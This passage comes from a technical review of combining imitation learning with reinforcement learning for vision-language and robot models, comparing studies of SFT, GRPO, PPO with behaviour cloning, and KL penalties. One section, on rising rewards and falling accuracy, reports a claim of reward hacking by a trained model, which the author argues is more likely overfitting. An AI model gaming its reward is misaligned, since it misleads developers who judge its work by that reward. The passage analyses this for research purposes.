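So a long game doesn't necessarily make a cloned VLM play badly, but the assumptions behind this result can fail. Error can still grow quadratically with the game's length if the expert's choices vary at random, and a model can't represent the choices of a demonstrator who used information missing from the model's prompt and image. The guarantees also cover only how the model performs relative to its demonstrator, so a perfect copy of a poor player satisfies them and still plays poorly.

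### Causal confusion

A model trained to imitate demonstrations can perform worse when it is given more information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the dashboard as well as the road, while the other sees only the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model that sees the light can predict braking almost perfectly from it, so it has little need to learn about pedestrians. It fails when it drives because the light comes on only after the model itself has braked. Mistaking something that accompanies the expert's action for the cause of that action is called causal confusion.

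The usual check, testing predictions on demonstrations held back from training, can't detect the problem, because the light and the braking go together there too. de Haan and colleagues confirmed this in the video game Pong by printing the previous action on the screen. The model that could see the printed action predicted the expert's moves better on held-out games but scored lower when it played. They also point to a driving experiment in a realistic video game by Dequan Wang and colleagues, where one model received the car's past positions and the other did not:

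| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions needed | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The ranges for collisions overlap, but every driving measure moved in the opposite direction to the prediction error.

A record of past actions often confuses a model trained on demonstrations, because people tend to continue what they are doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A VLM agent has this cue when its prompt lists its previous actions, as in the image-only version of ALFWorld. The problem also persists in large models. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), earlier work found that general-purpose robot policies tie their actions to the camera's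 viewpoint and ignore the instruction, and no remedy for one form of the problem has yet been shown to work on another. Researchers still disagree about the label for these failures, which some attribute to differences between the situations the expert faced and those the model faces.

Rewards can expose causal confusion because they depend on what happens when the model acts. de Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs hidden, tried hiding different subsets during the task, and kept the choice that earned the most reward. On two simple control tasks, this identified the right inputs within tens of episodes. The reward helps only if acting breaks the link between the cue and the right action. If the bowl also stands next to the cup throughout reward training, a model that looks for the bowl will keep earning full reward.

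### What reward training starts with

Reward training starts with the cloned model's probabilities, which determine what it can learn from. Suppose a useful move earns a reward of 1 and every other move earns 0. Before cloning, the model makes the useful move 5% of the time. The demonstrator never makes it, and after cloning the model makes it only 0.1% of the time.

| | Before cloning | After cloning |
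|---|---|---|
| Probability of the useful move | 5% | 0.1% |
| Chance that eight samples include it | 34% | 0.8% |
| Average number of groups of eight until it appears | 3 | 125 |
| Chance of making three such moves in a row | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in a billion |

When none of the eight samples includes the useful move, GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. PPO's critic doesn't solve this. It can rate the sampled moves as worse than expected, which makes them less likely, but the probability they lose goes mostly to moves that were already common. The useful move can still become more likely if training reinforces something similar in another situation, because the model uses the same weights in every situation. Otherwise, a move that the model almost never samples receives almost no reinforcement, however good it is.

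The same arithmetic explains why demonstrations often help. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video-generating model to solve mazes. The original model almost never produced a correct solution, and reward training worked poorly until SFT had taught it the basics. In *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026), a 3B VLM had to call tools in a set format and correct itself over several turns. Demonstrations taught it this procedure, which it would rarely have found by chance. On CVBench, a test of visual understanding, it scored 75.3% with reward training alone, 77.9% with SFT alone and 83.8% with both.

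Demonstrations also affect how varied a model's answers are when reward training begins. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary SFT makes a model overconfident and leaves later reward training with too few alternatives. They worked with text-only models and added a second target to SFT, a slightly more spread-out version of the model's own predictions. This raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 2.5 points after SFT, and the advantage grew to 5.0 points after reward training. Adding only an entropy bonus to SFT raised entropy but slightly lowered accuracy, so the kind of variety mattered. SFT may not always narrow a model, though, since entropy was 0.15 in the original model and 0.31 after ordinary SFT.

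It is harder to establish how much SFT is too much. *SPEAR* (2026) divided a set of mathematics problems between SFT and reward training of a text-only 4B model. Using 30% of the problems for SFT gave the best result, and larger shares gave steadily worse results. The paper suggests that too much imitation reduces exploration, but larger SFT shares also left fewer problems for reward training, which could cause the same decline.

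Finally, reward training inherits habits that already earn reward. When a reward depends only on the final answer, every token in a correct reply gets credit, including twenty unnecessary uses of "wait". Training therefore doesn't discourage harmless habits, and it weakens a harmful one only if the habit lowers the reward and the model sometimes tries something else. Both conditions can hold, as in *Super Mario Land*, where reward training improved on o3's imperfect demonstrations. But the correction can be slow. Poyarkov and colleagues found that PPO adapted a cloned robot policy's actions less readily than its handling of new images and instructions.

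### When imitated reasoning held a model back

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, tested what VLMs learn by imitating another model's reasoning. Their teacher was DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model that can't process images, so GPT-4o described each picture in words. DeepSeek-R1 then answered a question using the description, under instructions to write as if it were looking at the picture. Another model changed references to the "caption" to say "image" instead, and an automatic check kept only examples with correct final answers. This produced 126,413 examples for SFT and a separate, harder set of 25,195 for reward training.

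The reasoning still shows signs that it was written from text descriptions. In one example, which asks how many objects remain after removing all the balls, the reasoning includes a check that there are "no other balls mentioned", which makes sense for a description but not for a picture. A model that copies this reasoning learns to write as if it were examining an image, without learning how to examine one.

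SFT alone sharply lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score on six tests of mathematics and logic with images. The score fell from 31.8% to 21.6% after SFT on 25,000 examples, and to 12.7% after SFT on the full 126,000.

Reward training with GRPO did not repair the damage. The main comparison used two versions of Qwen2-VL-7B, an older model, only one of which had already learned to follow instructions. Each received GRPO either directly or after SFT on 25,000 examples.

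| Starting model | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, instruction-following version | 32.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, base version | 30.7% | 25.7% |

Even 5,000 SFT examples before GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score by 13.5% compared with GRPO alone. A model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples began GRPO with a higher reward than the model without SFT (about 0.20 versus 0.05) but ended with a lower one (about 0.35 versus 0.5).

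Chen, Tu and colleagues blame "pseudo reasoning paths", long, hesitant passages that imitate the teacher's style but add little information and sometimes contain errors. They argue that SFT locks the model into this style and limits what GRPO can explore. The reward curves fit that explanation, but three details of the experiment complicate it.

Hesitation itself may not be the problem. The 3B model scored 21.3% when it was trained on 55,000 examples chosen because they contained phrases such as "wait" and "double-check". It scored almost the same when trained on 25,000 examples from a set meant to exclude such phrases.

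The tests also cut off answers after 800 tokens. The models that had copied long reasoning wrote longer answers, so they may have lost some marks because their answers were unfinished. During SFT on 25,000 examples, sudden jumps in the loss made Qwen2-VL-7B collapse, so the researchers repeated the training until they got a normal run.

The token limit is unlikely to explain everything. Chen, Yu and colleagues allowed up to 24,000 tokens and still found that SFT followed by GRPO did worse than GRPO alone. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 50.3% on five tests before training, 51.4% after SFT, 55.1% after GRPO and 51.4% after SFT followed by GRPO. Reward training added nothing to the SFT model's average, and shortening the SFT stage to one pass through the data didn't help. With enough tokens to finish its answers, however, the SFT model scored slightly above the original model instead of far below it.

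### When imitation helped

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They built about 50,000 SFT examples and 30,000 reward-training questions from the same collection of diagrams, charts and science problems. The teacher models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, could see the images and were close relatives of the models being trained. The researchers used rejection sampling to select which of the teachers' answers to keep.

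The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests with images.

| Model | Untrained | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 34.7% | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 50.2% | 47.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 51.2% | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.9% |

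SFT before DAPO added 7.0 points over DAPO alone for the weakest model but made no difference for the strongest. According to Yu and colleagues, this is because a weak model gets most questions wrong on every attempt, so it has little to learn from in reward training until SFT makes some attempts succeed. A strong model already produces a mixture of right and wrong answers, so it has less to gain from demonstrations.

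SFT also needed fewer examples, performing about as well with 2,000 as GRPO did with 20,000. GRPO kept improving as the data grew to 20,000 examples, while SFT levelled off or declined slightly.

Yu and colleagues then compared their SFT data, which consisted of answers from the Qwen teachers, with Eureka-Distill, the dataset that Chen, Yu and colleagues had used. SFT on Eureka-Distill lowered scores more on three general visual tests. Telling the fine-tuned model to reason or not made little difference to its scores, so the researchers attribute the losses to training on answers that the base model would be unlikely to write. That inference is reasonable, although the two datasets may also differ in other ways.

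### Rising rewards and falling accuracy

In the same study, Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on sets of 5,000 and 10,000 questions. The training reward rose throughout, but accuracy on separate mathematics tests improved at first, levelled off and then declined. They call this pattern "deceptive rewards" and attribute it to reward hacking.

Ordinary overfitting explains the pattern at least as well. Nine tenths of the reward came from correct answers and only one tenth from the required format, so a model could gain little from formatting alone. In the experiments on dataset size, training ran for 200 updates with 512 questions each. A model trained on 5,000 questions therefore went through the whole set about 20 times, which gave it many chances to learn the peculiarities of those questions.

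Models trained with SFT before GRPO ended with lower training rewards than models trained with GRPO alone, but their test accuracy was equal or better. In the experiment by Chen, Tu and colleagues, models with SFT also ended with lower rewards, but their test accuracy was worse. A developer therefore can't tell from the training reward alone whether the demonstrations helped.

### Why the studies disagree

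Model strength explains part of the disagreement. Yu and colleagues found large benefits mainly in weaker models and almost none in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But strength can't explain why the studies got opposite results with models of the same name and size. Scores in the table are comparable only within each study, because the tests differ between studies.

| Study and model | Source of the copied reasoning | GRPO alone | SFT, then GRPO |
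|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Tu and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B | DeepSeek-R1, working from descriptions | 32.5% | 19.8% |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-7B | Related Qwen models that saw the images | 45.7% | 50.2% |
| Chen, Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | A Qwen model that had copied DeepSeek-R1's style | 55.1% | 51.4% |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Related Qwen models that saw the images | 54.2% | 55.2% |

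The source of the demonstrations better explains the difference on Qwen2-VL-7B. For their smaller SFT sets, Chen, Tu and colleagues kept the answers that two Qwen models assigned the lowest probability, expecting models to learn more from harder examples. This moved the training data further from what the models would write themselves.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) suggests why such data does harm. A model writing an answer chooses each token based on the unfinished text so far. SFT trains the model to continue texts that the teacher began, but at test time it has to continue texts that it began itself. SFT teaches efficiently when the two are similar, but when they are far apart, the model may learn to continue reasoning that it can't reliably produce or recover from. The same mismatch makes errors compound in driving, where the model encounters unfamiliar positions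 on the road instead of unfamiliar unfinished texts.

A teacher from a different model family isn't always harmful, however. Chen, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,000 text-only questions answered by DeepSeek-R1, and its average on the five visual tests rose from 50.3% to 52.5%. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the same questions instead, the average fell to 48.7%. DeepSeek-R1 could read everything it needed to answer these questions, whereas in Chen, Tu and colleagues' data it relied on another model's description of the picture. A teacher's quality of reasoning, access to the evidence and similarity to the student probably all matter.

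*LogT* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the demonstrations. In experiments on finding details in images, it applied the same reward training to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and to several versions of it that had received different SFT. Versions built on earlier SFT datasets improved briefly and then stalled. After 100 steps, they were often no better than the model that had skipped SFT, and sometimes worse. The version trained on *LogT*'s own demonstrations scored well above all of them. The comparison favours the paper's own data, but because the base model and reward training were the same, it shows that changing the demonstrations can determine whether SFT helps or hurts.

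## What happens when PPO and behaviour cloning are trained together

Developers can also keep the imitation loss during PPO. Whether that helps depends on how good the demonstrations are and on what the reward favours in the same situations.

### A choice between two actions

Suppose a model faces one situation with a good action and a bad one. It picks the good action with probability p, and the demonstrator picked it in a share q of the examples. D is the reward for the good action minus the reward for the bad one. D is positive when the training reward ranks the two actions correctly and negative when it ranks them the wrong way round. Without clipping, training on L_PPO + βL_BC then tries to maximise

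$$pD + \beta\left[q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\right]$$

With two options, p depends only on the difference z between their logits, and a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The reward therefore pushes z by p(1 − p)D. Imitation pushes it by β[q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p], which simplifies to β(q − p). Training settles where the two pushes cancel:

$$p(1-p)D + \beta(q-p) = 0$$

For any positive β and any q between 0 and 1, exactly one value of p satisfies this equation, and training moves towards it from any starting point. The table gives that value for a demonstrator who picks the good action only 20% of the time.

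| Training reward | β | Reward and imitation | Reward alone | Imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (D = 1) | 1 | 0.447 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Right (D = 1) | 0.1 | 0.922 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Wrong (D = −1) | 1 | 0.106 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Silent (D = 0) | any above 0 | 0.2 | no change | 0.2 |

In the first row, the reward is right but imitation holds the model back. The same conflict arose in GTR when the model imitated GPT-4o's flawed actions. Cutting β to a tenth removes most of the harm. When the reward is wrong as well, the model does worse than one trained only by imitation, but better than one trained only on the reward.

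The last row is the most worrying for abilities that the reward doesn't measure. If the reward scores both actions the same, it doesn't counteract the demonstrations, and β affects only how quickly the model comes to match them. A pretrained model that chose well 90% of the time would fall to 20%, whereas reward training alone would have left it at 90%.

The same formula shows whether bad demonstrations and a bad reward make each other's effects worse. The next table adds a good demonstrator (q = 0.8) and keeps β at 1.

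| | Good demonstrations | Bad demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Right reward | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| Wrong reward | 0.553 | 0.106 |

Switching to the wrong reward lowers the value by 0.34 in either column, and switching to bad demonstrations lowers it by 0.45 in either row. The effects of the two faults therefore add up without amplifying each other. The drops match exactly across columns and rows because the chosen numbers are symmetric, so they need not match in other cases.

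### What the example leaves out

A real model uses the same weights in every situation, so an update on one demonstrated situation also changes what the model does in others, including some with neither demonstrations nor rewards. The formula doesn't cover those changes, which can be in either direction.

The same β can also have different effects in different systems, because many PPO programs divide the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch. In the two-action example, only the sign of D then matters, and the reward's push becomes √(p(1 − p)). In the first case, p settles at 0.670 instead of 0.447, with the same β and demonstrations.

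Clipping applies to PPO's term but not to the imitation loss. Once an action's probability has risen by a fifth within a round, PPO can stop raising it, while the imitation loss still affects it. This changes how the probability moves during training more than where it settles, because it hardly changes within a round when the two terms are nearly balanced. The formula also uses exact averages, whereas a real model gets no reward for good actions it never samples.

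### A robot trained with and without imitation

The robot study by Poyarkov and colleagues, published in July 2026, is the fullest test of the combined loss on a large model. They used OpenVLA and the simulated plate task from Liu and colleagues' work. Every variant started from a version of OpenVLA that had already been trained to imitate a small set of expert demonstrations from a motion planner, so even "PPO alone" came after some imitation training. They trained a LoRA correction on top of that model.

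They then trained a cloned model on 2,000 expert demonstrations, stopping after 7,500 steps. One variant of PPO started from this cloned model. Another started from the earlier OpenVLA version, with a KL penalty for moving away from the cloned model. A third also started from the earlier version but used the 2,000 demonstrations directly, through the BC loss.

The tests covered 64 familiar episodes and 960 out-of-distribution (OOD) episodes, which differed from the training episodes in how the scene looked, how the instruction was worded or how the robot had to move.

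| Method | PPO steps | Familiar | OOD: movement | OOD: language | OOD: vision | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned model only | 0 | 82% | 46% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| PPO alone | 1 million | 75% | 67% | 62% | 65% | 64% |
| PPO from the cloned model | 1 million | 87% | 51% | 69% | 78% | 69% |
| PPO with BC | 1 million | 91% | 74% | 73% | 74% | 74% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 1 million | 93% | 79% | 76% | 76% | 77% |
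| PPO alone | 2 million | 92% | 82% | 75% | 76% | 77% |

After a million steps, PPO with either kind of continuing guidance beat PPO alone in every column of the results table. PPO alone caught up when trained for twice as long, so the study is evidence that imitation speeds up reward training, but not that it improves final performance.

Starting PPO from the cloned model gave the best score on visual changes but a poor one, 51%, on changes in movement. That is only five points above the cloned model itself and 16 below PPO trained without the 2,000 demonstrations. It is the only score at a million steps in this table that falls below PPO alone.

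The KL variant avoided that weakness, although its reference policy was the same cloned model that scored 46%. It had two advantages: its weights did not start at the cloned solution, and PPO continued for another 700,000 steps after the penalty ended at step 300,000.

Poyarkov and colleagues also looked for conflicts between the gradients of PPO and of the added losses and noticed none. The two-action formula predicts this for an expert demonstrator, because when q is close to 1 and D is positive, both terms push in the same direction for almost all of training. The study used only expert demonstrations, so it can't show what PPO with BC does when the demonstrations are biased. It also had only one or two training runs per variant, on one task and one model, so it can't reliably show small differences.

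One such difference is the KL penalty's three-point lead over BC. In a single situation the two are equivalent, because the KL form used here has the same balance point, with q as the probability that the reference policy gives to the good action. But BC pulls on the model only in situations from the demonstrations, while the KL penalty pulls on it in the situations the robot reaches itself. The penalty also passes on all the reference policy's action probabilities rather than just one demonstrated action. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that this makes it a smoother guide, but they did not test the two properties separately.

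### How strong to make imitation, and when to reduce it

The same study varied the starting value of β for the KL penalty. The first row, plain PPO, has no penalty.

| Starting β | Schedule | Familiar | OOD average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 75% | 64% |
| 0.1 | falls to zero | 68% | 52% |
| 0.3 | falls to zero | 82% | 63% |
| 0.6 | falls to zero | 93% | 77% |
| 0.6 | constant | 86% | 75% |

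The researchers conclude from this that stronger guidance works better. That holds for weights from 0.1 upwards, but a weak penalty did 12 points worse than no penalty on OOD episodes. The method doesn't obviously explain this dip, which may come from differences between training runs. They tested no weight above 0.6 and did not repeat the test for BC, so the best weight for either loss is unknown.

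Reducing β to zero helped slightly compared with keeping it constant. The two-action formula gives a reason. An imperfect demonstrator keeps p below 1 while β is above zero, but if the reward is right, the balance point moves towards 1 as β shrinks. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) states that a different imitation loss, used directly in a robot-learning method, also keeps the policy from improving much beyond the demonstrations.

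An earlier method built the reduction into its design. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated five-fingered hand to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer a nail. Their method, Demo Augmented Policy Gradient (DAPG), first clones 25 demonstrations per task. It then adds an imitation term to each reward-training update, with the weight

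$$w = \lambda_0\,\lambda_1^{k}\,\max A$$

Here k counts the updates, max A is the largest advantage in the current batch, λ₀ is 0.1 and λ₁ is 0.95. DAPG uses a natural policy gradient instead of PPO, and its small networks receive joint angles and object positions, not images.

The hammer task shows why the demonstrations were still useful after cloning. The cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. The robot could use what the demonstrations contained about the swing only after reward training had made the grasp reliable.

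DAPG shrinks the weight on the demonstrations because the demonstrated actions are at least as good as the policy's own early in training, but not later. It reached 90% success after 30 to 55 updates, depending on the task. By then λ₁ᵏ had fallen to between 21% and 6% of its initial value, so the later updates depended mostly on rewards. Reward training from scratch needed about 3.5 to 29 times as many updates, even with a hand-designed reward that guided it through the task. With a reward only for completing the task, it never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

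Because the weight is tied to max A, the imitation term also shrinks when no action in a batch has a large advantage. This protects the model when the reward gives no signal about any behaviour in the batch, but not when it gives no signal about one habit and does about others.

Reducing the imitation weight β also can't repair damage that imitation has already done where the reward doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. Suppose imitation has cut the probability of a good action from 90% to 20% and β then falls to zero. The reward still doesn't favour the good action, so nothing raises its probability again. When the demonstrations are good but the reward doesn't distinguish the actions, reducing β can itself cause harm, as in GTR, where the agent's reasoning began to lose consistency as its imitation weight fell.

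The small number of demonstrations also made DAPG practical. *PIRLNav* (2023) notes that 25 demonstrations per task fit in a computer's memory, whereas replaying a large collection efficiently during reward training is itself a research problem.

In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained Octo-small, a compact vision-language-action model, with both losses. They kept the weight on behaviour cloning at 1 and raised the weight on PPO from 0 towards 1, mostly within the first 100,000 of 500,000 steps. They did this because the critic's early estimates can be poor enough to ruin a good policy. Giving both losses equal weight from the start slowed learning but led to a similar final result.

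Across ten simulated tasks, the model trained jointly with PPO and behaviour cloning succeeded in 93% of episodes. SFT on the same ten demonstrations per task reached 70%, while PPO alone reached 24% and never succeeded on five of the tasks. Behaviour cloning continued throughout joint training, yet the robot finished its fastest episodes in about 42 steps, compared with 67 after SFT. To open a window, the SFT model raised the arm, lowered it and then pushed, while the jointly trained model went straight to the handle. However, the set of demonstrations changed during training, which affects how this result should be interpreted.

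### A reference policy that is wrong and confident

A KL penalty carries a risk that BC on fixed demonstrations doesn't, because it also applies in situations the demonstrations don't cover. The reference policy has to extrapolate in those situations, and Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that it can do so with high confidence.

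They studied simulated robots with continuous movements, where a policy outputs a mean action μ and a variance σ² that expresses its uncertainty. They expected a cloned policy to become less certain away from the demonstrations. Instead, its variance fell almost to zero there. The penalty for departing from a reference policy with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀² contains the term

$$\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

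If the robot's action differs from the reference by 0.1, this term is 0.5 when the reference variance is 0.01 and 5 when it is 0.001. A reference policy with a tenth of the variance therefore pulls the robot's action toward its own ten times as strongly, whether or not the reference action is good.

To test whether confidence alone could cause harm, Rudner and colleagues reduced the variance of a reference policy while keeping its mean actions fixed at a level that earned 60% of the best possible return. Training became unstable, and returns grew more slowly or collapsed. In a door-opening task, they compared several reference policies with different uncertainty estimates but the same mean actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time. Reward training reached at most 20% success and later got worse when the estimates came from ordinary neural networks. It reached nearly 100% when they came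 from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows farther from its data.

These policies were small and produced numbers instead of text, so the exact failure doesn't carry over to a VLM. A milder version can. Rudner and colleagues used the form of the penalty that swaps the two policies, KL(π_θ‖π_ref). In the two-action example, training with that form settles at

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{D/\beta}$$

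With a correct reward (D = 1) and β = 1, a reference policy that gives the good action a 20% chance leads to p = 0.40, while one that gives it a 0.1% chance leads to p = 0.003. With the form used in the OpenVLA study, the second value would be 0.03, which is better but still poor. The OpenVLA robot may have avoided this problem because its reference policy was fairly capable on unfamiliar episodes and because the penalty ended early.

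### Demonstrations that cover what the reward misses

Imitation during reward training can also protect an ability, if the demonstrations show it and the reward doesn't measure it. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, trained robots by reward in a simulator and then used them on real tables. A simulator differs from the real world in textures, lighting and how objects move. The simulated reward doesn't measure how well the robot handles these differences, so the robot can lose its skill with real images while its simulated score rises.

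RL-Co first trains a VLA on a mixture of 20 to 50 real demonstrations and 1,000 simulated ones per task. Then, in every reward-training update in the simulator, it adds an imitation loss on the real demonstrations, weighted by β. The table gives average success on four real tasks. OpenVLA was trained with PPO, and π0.5, a newer VLA, with ReinFlow, another reward-training method.

| Training | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
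|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real demonstrations | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Imitation of real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| RL-Co | 64.0% | 66.1% |

Removing the real demonstrations from the reward-training stage substantially lowered π0.5's success rate at picking up and placing an object. Removing them from both stages lowered it to 6.3%, compared with 81.3% for the full method. RL-Co also beat pure imitation at every value of β the researchers tried. They trained one model per condition and tested it in two sessions, so the averages are rough, but this imprecision is too small to explain the largest gaps.

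This is the case where the reward gives no information, but with good demonstrations instead of bad ones. In such cases the reward doesn't counteract the imitation loss, which therefore preserves or damages an ability depending on what the demonstrator did. The real demonstrations here were all successful and came from human operators.

### Copying only when every attempt fails

In *S-GRPO*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) change the imitation weight from one question to the next, rather than over time as in all the schedules so far. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on tasks with short answers and no written reasoning, such as captioning photographs, solving geometry problems and describing chest X-rays.

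For each question, the model produces five answers. A separate language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, compares each one with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. If at least one answer gets a 1, training continues with GRPO. If all five fail, GRPO alone would provide no learning signal, so S-GRPO replaces the least likely answer with the reference and gives it a reward of 1. The average reward is then 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4. The reference gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and each of the four remaining answers gets −0.5.

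At the start of an update, the reference contributes as much to the gradient as behaviour cloning with a weight of 0.4. This weight drops to zero on each question as soon as the model can answer it in one of five attempts, so no one has to choose a schedule for it.

The table shows the captioning results. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones, and MME is a broad test of visual understanding. The GRPO stage after SFT used GRPON, a version for models that answer without reasoning.

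| Training on captions | CIDEr | MME |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 2,333 |
| GRPO | 0.27 | 2,302 |
| SFT on all weights | 1.02 | 735 |
| SFT, then GRPON | 0.99 | 901 |
| S-GRPO, reference always added | 1.02 | 2,210 |
| S-GRPO, reference added after failure | 1.01 | 2,301 |

S-GRPO learned to write captions as well as SFT did, with almost no loss on MME. Adding the reference to every group barely improved captions and lowered the MME score by about 90 points. Making the checker stricter had a similar effect. When it accepted only a perfect match, failures became more common, the model copied more often, and its MME score fell to 2,226. CIDEr rewards similar wording, so some of the large gain on captions reflects a learned style rather than a better understanding of the photographs.

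S-GRPO assumes that its reference answers are correct. A reference enters the group with full reward whatever its quality, and the checker also uses it to judge the model's own answers. If the reference is wrong, five correct answers could all fail. The update would then make the wrong reference more likely and the correct answers less likely. Faulty demonstrations and faulty rewards usually have separate causes, but here a single labelling error produces both, which is the worst case in the two-by-two table. Yan and colleagues did not test S-GRPO with deliberately wrong references.

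Copying after failure doesn't always combine the strengths of both methods. Chen, Yu and colleagues tried a similar rule with long written solutions to mathematics and science questions. When they applied the SFT loss to every question, it dominated training, slowed the rise in reward and made replies much longer. They therefore applied it only to questions where every attempt had failed and used GRPO on the rest. This combination averaged 53.6% accuracy over five tests, compared with 51.4% for SFT alone and 55.1% for GRPO alone.

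In another version, the model received the teacher's full solution to such questions at first, then only its opening, and finally none of it. The SFT loss on the teacher's text had a weight of 0.2. This version scored 54.9%, close to GRPO alone but no better. On the hardest of the five tests it scored 29.8%, compared with 29.0% for GRPO, and it lost about a point on another.

The results probably differ from S-GRPO's because of how well GRPO worked alone in each case. It achieved little on captions, so the references gave the model something it could not learn through GRPO alone. GRPO already worked well on the mathematics tests, where the model copied the solutions' long-winded style along with their content.

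### Experiments with worse demonstrations

No published experiment on a VLM or VLA appears to isolate how biased demonstrations and a flawed reward interact under a joint loss. Such an experiment would need at least four versions of the same model, one for each combination of good or biased demonstrations and good or flawed reward, with other abilities tested before and after training. The available studies vary the demonstrations but keep the reward fixed.

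The closest experiment on joint training of a vision-language-action model is part of the Octo-small study. Wang and colleagues began with ten expert demonstrations and, during training, added the robot's own successful episodes if they were no longer than the longest demonstration. This reached 77% success on an object-pushing task, compared with 34% for supervised fine-tuning. When they used only the original ten demonstrations throughout, joint training brought only a marginal improvement. When they added the robot's episodes without filtering them, success was roughly 10% lower than with the full method.

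Worse demonstrations lowered performance even when the model was also trained with PPO, but demonstration quality was not the only thing that mattered. The unfiltered set also differed in size and variety, and fixed expert demonstrations did not clearly do better than unfiltered ones. The comparison covers only one task.

Smaller game-playing networks allow a cleaner test. In *Proximal Policy Distillation*, Spigler (2024) combined PPO with a KL penalty that pulls the student towards a teacher network, then damaged the teachers by adding random noise to their weights. A damaged network makes the same mistakes whenever the same situation recurs, so a student can learn them. Scores are given as fractions of the undamaged teacher's score.

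| Games | Damaged teacher | Student that only copies | Student with PPO and copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Atari games | 34% | 46% | 64% |
| Four Procgen games | 65% | 64% | 71% |

Rewards helped the students improve on a bad teacher but not recover the full score. Both results fit the case where the reward is right and the demonstrations are bad, and the model ends up between what the reward favours and what the demonstrations teach. The ranges are wide, at 48% to 80% for the Atari students trained with PPO, and the comparison has no student trained by PPO alone, so it can't show whether a damaged teacher is better than none. In a separate test on the same Atari games, Spigler found that students learned faster with a heavier penalty but surpassed their teacher by more with a lighter one.

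Older work with other reward-training methods also found that poor demonstrations do harm even when the agent learns from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2018) replaced 30%, 50% or 80% of a trained agent's actions with the ones it rated worst. This hurt pure behaviour cloning most, but it also badly hurt DQfD, which combines rewards with imitation. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (2019) mixed expert and imperfect demonstrations in different proportions for a simulated running robot, and the quality of the demonstrations significantly affected every method it compared.

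## How to learn from flawed demonstrations

Reducing the imitation weight during training weakens the influence of good and bad demonstrations alike. Developers can instead try to separate the two by discarding or marking the poor examples, replacing them with the model's own successes, or training the imitating model to keep a wider range of responses possible where examples are few.

### Copying only the better tokens

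In *VLM Q-Learning*, Grigsby, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small VLMs on recordings that consisted largely of bad play. They gave the VLM a critic in the form of a second output layer. For every token in the vocabulary, it estimates the return that would follow if the model wrote that token next. Call this estimate Q(s, a), where s is the prompt, the image and the reply so far. Training copies a demonstrated token a only if

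$$Q(s,a) > \sum_k \pi_\theta(k|s)\,Q(s,k) + m$$

The sum is the average value of the tokens the model itself would write, and m is a margin, so the model copies only tokens whose estimated advantage is greater than m. This method is called advantage-filtered SFT (AFSFT).

Suppose a model would write "+" with probability 0.6, "−" with 0.3 and an illegal "7" with 0.1, and the critic values them at 5, 2 and −1. The probability-weighted average is 3.5, so with m = 0, training copies a demonstrated "+" and ignores a demonstrated "−" or "7". Because the filter works on single tokens, it can also keep the correctly formatted part of a bad reply and drop the token that names the bad move.

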